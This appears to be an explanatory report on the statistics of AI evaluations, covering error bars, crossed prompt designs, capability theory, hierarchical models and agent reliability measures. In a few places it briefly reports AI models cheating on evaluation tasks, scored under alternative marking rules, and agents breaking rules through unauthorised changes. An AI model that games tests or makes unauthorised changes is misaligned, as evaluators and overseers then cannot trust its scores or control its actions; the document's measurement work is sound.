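ARC Prize's two harnesses and METR's three marking rules suggest that an evaluation report could give a standard result, a best-effort result and results under alternative scoring rules. The standard result uses the same harness for every model, so that readers can compare models. The best-effort result uses the best set-up the evaluator could find, and is a better guide to what users or attackers might achieve. The results under alternative scoring rules show whether the conclusion depends on how the evaluator counts doubtful attempts, such as those with cheating.

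Evaluators should state the budget behind a best-effort score, because more effort might always have raised it. They should also report how many set-ups they tried, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Astra's 99.9% is the best of six adapter runs, the lowest of which scored 96.7%.

The three parts differ greatly in cost. Astra's 12 runs on the unpublished games cost about $360,000 at the prices ARC Prize reports, two thirds of it for the Standard harness. Once someone has identified the doubtful attempts, an evaluator can mark the same attempts under a second rule without new runs. An evaluator who can afford only one harness can therefore still report scores under several marking rules, and can choose the main rule before seeing the results.

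## Test designs that measure the instability

Evaluators can publish a separate score for each of a few harnesses or marking rules. They can't publish one for every possible wording, test item or repeated run, because the possibilities are endless and a test uses only a sample. But they can estimate how much the score would change with a different sample, and one well-planned test can do this for all three.

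### Error bars for one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the basic statistics. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from an imaginary, unlimited supply of similar questions. The score on question i is

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ,

where xᵢ is the model's average on that question over many attempts and εᵢ is the luck of one attempt. The mean of n independent questions has a standard error of √(Var(s)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way.

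Repeating the test reduces only the variance from luck. Suppose the model's chance x of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Then Var(x) is 1/12 and the average variance from luck is 1/6. With K attempts per question, the total variance is (1 + 2/K)/3 times the variance with one attempt. Four attempts halve the variance, but even unlimited attempts leave a third of it, which only more questions can reduce.

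Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the luck. At temperature zero, the model always gets right a yes-or-no question that it used to get right 60% of the time, and always gets wrong one that it used to get right 40% of the time. In the same example, the luck disappears but Var(x) triples to 1/4. The total variance is the same as for one ordinary attempt, and repeated attempts can no longer reduce it.

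The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Many reading tests have several questions about the same passage, so a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller accounts for this by treating the questions about each passage as a cluster. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in ten languages, it raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62.

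To compare two models, Miller subtracts their scores question by question. The models usually do badly on the same questions, so much of the variation between questions cancels out. He illustrates this with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on one benchmark, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 3.8 points. Dreadnought leads by about three points on two others, which makes it look better overall, but the confidence intervals for both leads include zero.

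The same statistics show whether a planned test is large enough. With typical assumptions, a benchmark needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a real three-point difference, and many tests of frontier models have far fewer.

### When the usual formula fails

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to using Miller's formula on small tests. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve, but the curve can be a poor fit when there are few results.

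Suppose a model gets all 20 questions right. The formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval is 100% to 100%. If the model gets 19 right, the interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927 and gives 84% to 100% for 20 right answers and 76% to 99% for 19. They also recommend a Bayesian interval. If every true success rate is equally plausible before the test, then after S right answers out of N, the true rate has a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution. For 20 out of 20, the resulting interval is 83.9% to 99.9%.

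In a simulation of 80,000 small tests with known success rates, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time for tests with 100 questions. This error is modest, equivalent to intervals about a tenth too narrow, but it matters more for rare abilities. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task 1% of the time, 37% of tests with 100 attempts will have no successes, and the usual formula then gives an interval of 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval would extend to 3.7%, close to the 3% that the 3/n rule gives.

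Evaluators don't have to fix the number of attempts in advance. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends computing a Bayesian interval for the score and adding attempts until the interval reaches a width chosen beforehand. It also recommends calling one model better only if the two models' intervals don't overlap, which is stricter than necessary. If two independent scores each have a standard error of 2 points, a lead of about 5.5 points is significant at the 5% level, but the 95% intervals overlap until the lead reaches about 7.8 points.

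### Splitting the variance between items, prompts and runs

None of these intervals allows for the wording of the prompt. If the evaluator uses one prompt, its effect is the same in every answer, so nothing in the data reveals how large it is. To measure it, the evaluator can use a crossed design, in which the model answers every item with every prompt, preferably more than once. The score on item i with prompt j in run k is then

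sᵢⱼₖ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₖ.

Here μ is the overall average, aᵢ is how much easier or harder the item is than average, and bⱼ is how much the prompt raises or lowers scores on all items. The interaction cᵢⱼ is the extra effect of that prompt on that item, and eᵢⱼₖ is the random variation in one run.

A test with two items and two prompts shows how to separate these parts. The numbers are success rates over many runs, so luck has averaged out:

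| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Item 2 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Mean | 60% | 40% | 50% |

Item 1 is 20 points easier than average, and prompt A is 10 points better than average. Adding both to the average success rate of 50% gives an expected rate of 80% for item 1 with prompt A. The actual rate is 90%, so the interaction is 10 points. Evaluators usually have only a few runs, and they need to run some combinations of item and prompt at least twice to tell an interaction from luck.

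If σₐ, σ_b, σ_c and σₑ are the standard deviations of the four parts, a test with I items, J prompts and K runs has a standard error of

√(σₐ²/I + σ_b²/J + σ_c²/(IJ) + σₑ²/(IJK)).

Suppose a benchmark has 500 items and the standard deviations are 35 points for items, 4 for prompts, 18 for the interaction and 25 for runs. (These would fit a model that gets about 68% of answers right.) With one prompt and one run, the four terms under the root are 2.45, 16, 0.65 and 1.25. The prompt has by far the smallest standard deviation but contributes almost four fifths of the variance, because the others average out over 500 items. This is how different designs compare:

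| Design | Model calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one run | 500 | 4.5 points |
| One prompt, ten runs | 5,000 | 4.4 points |
| One prompt, ten times as many items | 5,000 | 4.1 points |
| Ten prompts, one run each | 5,000 | 2.1 points |
| Ten prompts, each on a different 50 items | 500 | 2.4 points |

Ten prompts therefore halve the error, while ten repeats, which take as many calls, hardly change it. The design in the bottom row does nearly as well without any extra calls. It gives a good average but a poor estimate of each prompt's effect, and it can't separate the interaction from chance. PromptEval saves calls in a similar way.

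An evaluator who applied Miller's formula to the first design would report an error of 2.1 points instead of 4.5. Ten repeats would reduce the reported error to 1.8, but the true error would still be 4.4. Using ten prompts and treating all 5,000 answers as independent would be worse, giving a reported error of 0.7 points.

Comparing two models on the same items and prompts doesn't solve the problem, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit the other. Suppose both models have the standard deviations above, their item difficulties correlate at 0.5 and their prompt effects at 0.2, and the interactions and luck are independent. The difference between their scores then has a standard error of 5.6 points with one prompt and 2.3 with ten. For the single prompt, Miller's paired formula would give a standard error of 2.5 points, so a six-point lead would look significant when the prompt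 could easily have caused it.

The benefit of using several prompts depends on how much scores vary between them. When Hua and colleagues used a language model to mark the answers, scores on one benchmark had a standard deviation of only half a point across templates. If σ_b is 0.5 instead of 4, the error is 2.1 points with one prompt and one run, 1.9 with ten repeats, and 1.6 with ten prompts. An evaluator has to try several prompts to find out which case applies, and even ten give only a rough estimate of σ_b. If the average scores for ten prompts have a standard deviation of 4 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 2.8 to 7.3.

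### What the error bars are around

An error bar is useful only if readers know which quantity the score estimates. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that most evaluations leave this unstated. They start from classical test theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. It treats the observed score φᵢ on an item as a true score θᵢ plus an error, φᵢ = θᵢ + εᵢ. It assumes that the error averages zero and doesn't depend on ability, so the error cancels out over many items.

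Jo and Wilson think this is fairly reasonable for people but wrong for AI systems, whose errors often depend systematically on the test conditions. They therefore extend the equation:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ.

Here s is the shift due to the wording xᵢ, r is the shift due to settings h, such as the temperature, and g is the shift due to the context c, such as the system prompt. The dots stand for further influences. Repeating the test under the same conditions does not remove any of these shifts.

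One observed score can't determine both θᵢ and s(xᵢ). If a model scores 60% on an item, its true score could be 60% with no shift, or 70% with a wording that lowers the score by 10 points. Jo and Wilson therefore assume that the shifts average zero over all natural wordings of the question. This defines capability as average performance over those wordings, which suits claims about typical use but not claims about what a model can do with the best prompt. For the latter, θᵢ would be the highest score, and every other wording would have a negative shift.

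Ordinary benchmarks don't representatively sample the ways a question could be worded. Their creators choose a range of questions but usually write each in only one way, and the same people write them all. If their style suits a model, it raises the model's score on all the questions, and averaging over questions doesn't remove the effect. Generating several versions of each question helps, but this assumes that the generator produces a representative sample of wordings.

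Even with several wordings, the same answers can support different conclusions about capability. To show this, Jo and Wilson tested seven open-weight models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma families on eight tasks from two benchmarks that have reworded versions. They analysed the results using four theories, each with an added term for the wording:

- Classical test theory reports the average score.
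- Item response theory estimates an ability θ that can't be observed directly. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − bᵢ)), where bᵢ is the item's difficulty.
- A cognitive diagnostic model estimates which skills the system has. In the version they used, a question requires all of its listed skills. If a sum needs addition and subtraction, a model with both might still slip 10% of the time, and a model without one might guess correctly 20% of the time.
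- A Bayesian network of skills adds links between the skills, so that evidence about one changes the estimate of another.

The first two theories mostly ranked the models in the same order. However, one Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a higher estimated ability on the one with harder questions. Item response theory also distinguished between some models with similar averages using fewer questions, though it needs reliable estimates of each question's difficulty.

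Estimates from the two skill-based theories differed more. The AI models did badly at recommending films and judging causes, but better at detecting sarcasm. Under the simpler theory, the poor film recommendations had to be attributed to weak social reasoning. Under the network theory, they could be attributed to a lack of world knowledge, so its estimates of social reasoning were much higher. The difference came from the skills the researchers had included in each theory, and the test answers alone can't show which theory is right.

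Jo and Wilson don't claim that any of the four is correct. They estimate the uncertainty of average scores by resampling whole items, each with all its wordings. This works if every item has its own rewordings. But if all items share the same ten prompts, as in the example with 500 items, the method would underestimate the error, giving less than 1.7 points instead of 2.1, because it misses the effect a prompt has on every item at once.

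For published evaluations, they propose an Evaluation Card that covers four things:

1. What a higher score means, such as a better average or more skills.
2. Whether the tasks have a meaningful structure, such as a set of underlying skills.
3. Which sources of variation the evaluator averaged over and which stayed fixed. In their own experiment, they averaged over wordings but kept the sampling settings and context fixed.
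4. Whether the conclusions hold under other plausible theories.

The third item is probably the most useful. It would have required the first evaluator in the example above to disclose that the 2.1-point error applied to only one prompt.

### Borrowing strength from related tests

Tests of frontier models often have too few items to support many separate estimates. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes the UK AI Security Institute's method for such cases. It uses hierarchical models, which group repeated runs by item, items by subject, and subjects by wider field. The institute also provides *HiBayES* as software for analysing logs from Inspect, a program for running evaluations.

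A hierarchical model moves each estimate towards the average of its group, and moves it further when there is less data. Suppose an AI averages 60% across many subjects, and its true scores in those subjects have a standard deviation of 10 points. In one subject, it gets 9 out of 10 questions right. With ten questions, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 15 points, so the result is weak evidence that the AI is unusually good at this subject, and the hierarchical model estimates its true score at 69%. If the AI had got 180 out of 200 right, the estimate would be 87%.

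Luettgau and colleagues say that such statistical models remain stable with fewer than 20 results per group. On average, their estimates are more accurate than separate estimates for each subject. But the method assumes that the groups resemble one another, which is risky for systems with uneven abilities. If the AI model really were excellent at one dangerous subject, the estimate from a ten-question test would be 20 points too low. Evaluators should therefore publish the separate results too, particularly for abilities that could be dangerous even if the AI model is bad at everything else.

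The method also helps with thresholds. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a safety rule that applies when a model gets more than 25% of a test right, and ask whether a score of 24.9% is harmless and one of 25.1% risky. A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the model's true rate is above the threshold. With 100 questions and no prior information, 24 right answers give a probability of 44%, and 26 give 62%. A regulator could then decide how much risk to accept. A rule that applied whenever the probability exceeded 10% would cover any model with 20 or more right answers.

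In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommended related methods in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. The paper distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance on all similar questions). In the example with 500 items, one prompt and one run, the standard error for that prompt is 1.1 points for benchmark accuracy and 2.1 points for generalized accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark even if there is no good evidence that they differ on similar questions.

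NIST analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks using statistical mixed models, which estimate both question difficulty and language model ability. They also split the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tests, but was unreliable in different ways on each task. On questions about tables of data, the language models were fairly consistent on each question but varied more from question to question. They were less consistent on each question when the questions were about logical fallacies.

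Mixed models often gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but they need more assumptions. Adding a term for each prompt would extend NIST's split to the crossed design.

### Measuring the reliability of agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents for several kinds of instability. The Princeton researchers borrowed the idea from aviation and nuclear engineering, where regulators don't accept a good average as proof of safety. They defined twelve measures in four groups:

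- Consistency is whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar amounts of time and money.
- Robustness is how much accuracy remains after paraphrased instructions, faults in tools, or harmless changes such as a different date format.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results and distinguishes its successes from its failures.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks rules, such as those against unauthorised changes, and how much harm this does.

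One study tested 15 models on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task about a dozen times: five times as written, then with five paraphrases of the instructions, with a 20% chance of injected faults, and with altered tools.

For each task, the measure of consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. With five runs, all successes or all failures give 1, and four successes give 0.36. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. It also overstates consistency when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run should score 0, but would average 0.2 with five runs.

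Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that solved a task once often failed when they tried it again. Across attempts, they tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. Models differed more in how they handled paraphrased instructions than in how they handled tool faults, since most handled the faults well. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a task.

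The measures don't fully separate the sources of variance. Prompt robustness is accuracy on paraphrased instructions divided by accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1. If paraphrasing makes an agent fail 20 tasks it used to solve and solve 20 it used to fail, the agent still scores 1, although a task-by-task comparison would reveal the change. The researchers also used only one harness per benchmark, and GPT-4o wrote all the paraphrases.

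Errors in the benchmark caused some of the apparent unreliability. An earlier analysis had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. When the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task correctly is marked as failing and so seems overconfident. Agents' confidence matched their results more closely on the corrected set.

How much reliability an agent needs depends on its use. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant for someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. They suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to regular use.

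### Unknown users, rare failures and expensive tasks

All these designs need a sample of prompts, but nobody knows how people will word their requests. Jo and Wilson call the true distribution fundamentally unknowable. Evaluators can partly address this by reporting results separately for several kinds of prompt. If a model scores 70% with detailed instructions and 60% with brief ones, any mixture of the two gives between 60% and 70%, and a company can weight the two scores to match its own users. These scores don't show how the model would perform on a third kind of prompt that the evaluator hasn't thought of.

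Evaluators can underestimate the standard error when all their prompts come from a single source. In the example with 500 items, suppose one language model writes all ten prompts, and its style gives their effects a correlation of 0.5. The true standard error is then about 3.4 points instead of 2.1, but the evaluator would report about 1.9 because the prompts would give similar scores. Collecting prompts from different people, or from logs of real use, would probably be better than generating more paraphrases with the same model.

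Averages also hide rare but serious failures, even when their error bars are narrow. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity, so an agent that causes the worst possible harm in 1% of tasks still scores 0.99. They recommend treating any fall in safety as a separate limit. A crossed test can show which combinations of item and prompt fail, but its sample may not include the unusual inputs that trigger some failures. Finding those inputs takes a deliberate search, such as using FormatSpread to look for bad formats or training opponents against KataGo.

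Testing agents with several prompts can be prohibitively expensive. Luettgau and colleagues note that a single task in some benchmarks may cost hundreds of dollars. At $200 per attempt, running 500 tasks with ten prompts each would cost $1 million. Dividing the tasks among the ten prompts, so that each task runs once, would cost $100,000, the same as using one prompt.

The best way to spend the budget changes when there are few tasks. METR has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. With that many tasks and the same standard deviations as before, one prompt and one run give a standard error of 9.3 points. Ten repeats reduce it to 8.2, and ten prompts reduce it to 6.6. Even unlimited prompts and runs would leave an error of 6.3 points, because 31 tasks are a small sample of the tasks that could have been used. Reducing the error further would require more tasks, which are expensive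 to write.

Official guidance doesn't settle how to make this trade-off. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to balance the number of items and trials against their budget, but leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice. Its guidance doesn't directly cover tests of agents. NIST's other document, a draft guide described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, was open for comments until the end of March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) brought the findings on agent reliability to NIST's attention.

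A simple average can be enough for a development team, which may only need to know whether today's version of a model beats yesterday's under its usual test conditions. Some people doubt that benchmarks need anything more. Jo and Wilson describe their view that benchmarks are engineering aids, and that a simple average is good enough if it helps developers improve their models quickly. Jo and Wilson accept such uses, but point out that people often reuse the scores to make wider claims about progress or safety. A quick average isn't adequate evidence for those claims, and the team that produced it may have no control over how others use it.

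### What laboratories report

Laboratories have adopted the simpler parts of these designs inconsistently. According to Miller, the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 was unusual in 2024 because it gave confidence intervals for many benchmarks. But its intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow, because they did not account for the clustering of questions about the same passage. The report also used the formula for right-or-wrong answers on tests with partial credit, which made some other intervals too wide.

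In 2025, Luettgau and colleagues wrote that most evaluation reports gave no measure of uncertainty. In September 2026, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* still described this omission as the status quo, along with calculating statistics directly from the verdicts of a language model used as a judge. Both works promote better methods, so their descriptions of existing practice may be a little harsh.

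Calculating statistics directly from a judge's verdicts can give a precise but wrong answer. Suppose a judge marks 80% of 5,000 answers as right. The standard error is only about 0.6 points, but people check a random 200 of the answers and find that the judge was too generous by five points on average. Repeated runs with the same judge would not have revealed this error. The corrected score is 75%, and its uncertainty has to include that of the correction, which rests on only 200 answers.

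The published tests of OpenAI's 2026 models show that testing practice is uneven. ARC Prize's two sets of scores for GPT-6 Astra revealed far more than one score would have, but because each test was run only once, they give no direct estimate of the variation between runs. OpenAI compared scores from different harnesses. Error bars would not have corrected that comparison, because they describe random variation and the difference between harnesses is systematic.

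METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol was closer to the designs described here because it used repeated attempts at each task and gave confidence intervals for two of the three time horizons. METR thinks the amount of cheating may depend on how the tasks are worded, and a crossed design with several prompts could also test this.

Better error bars may not change how people use scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges* leaves open whether people would ignore uncertainty when making decisions even if the statistics were sound.
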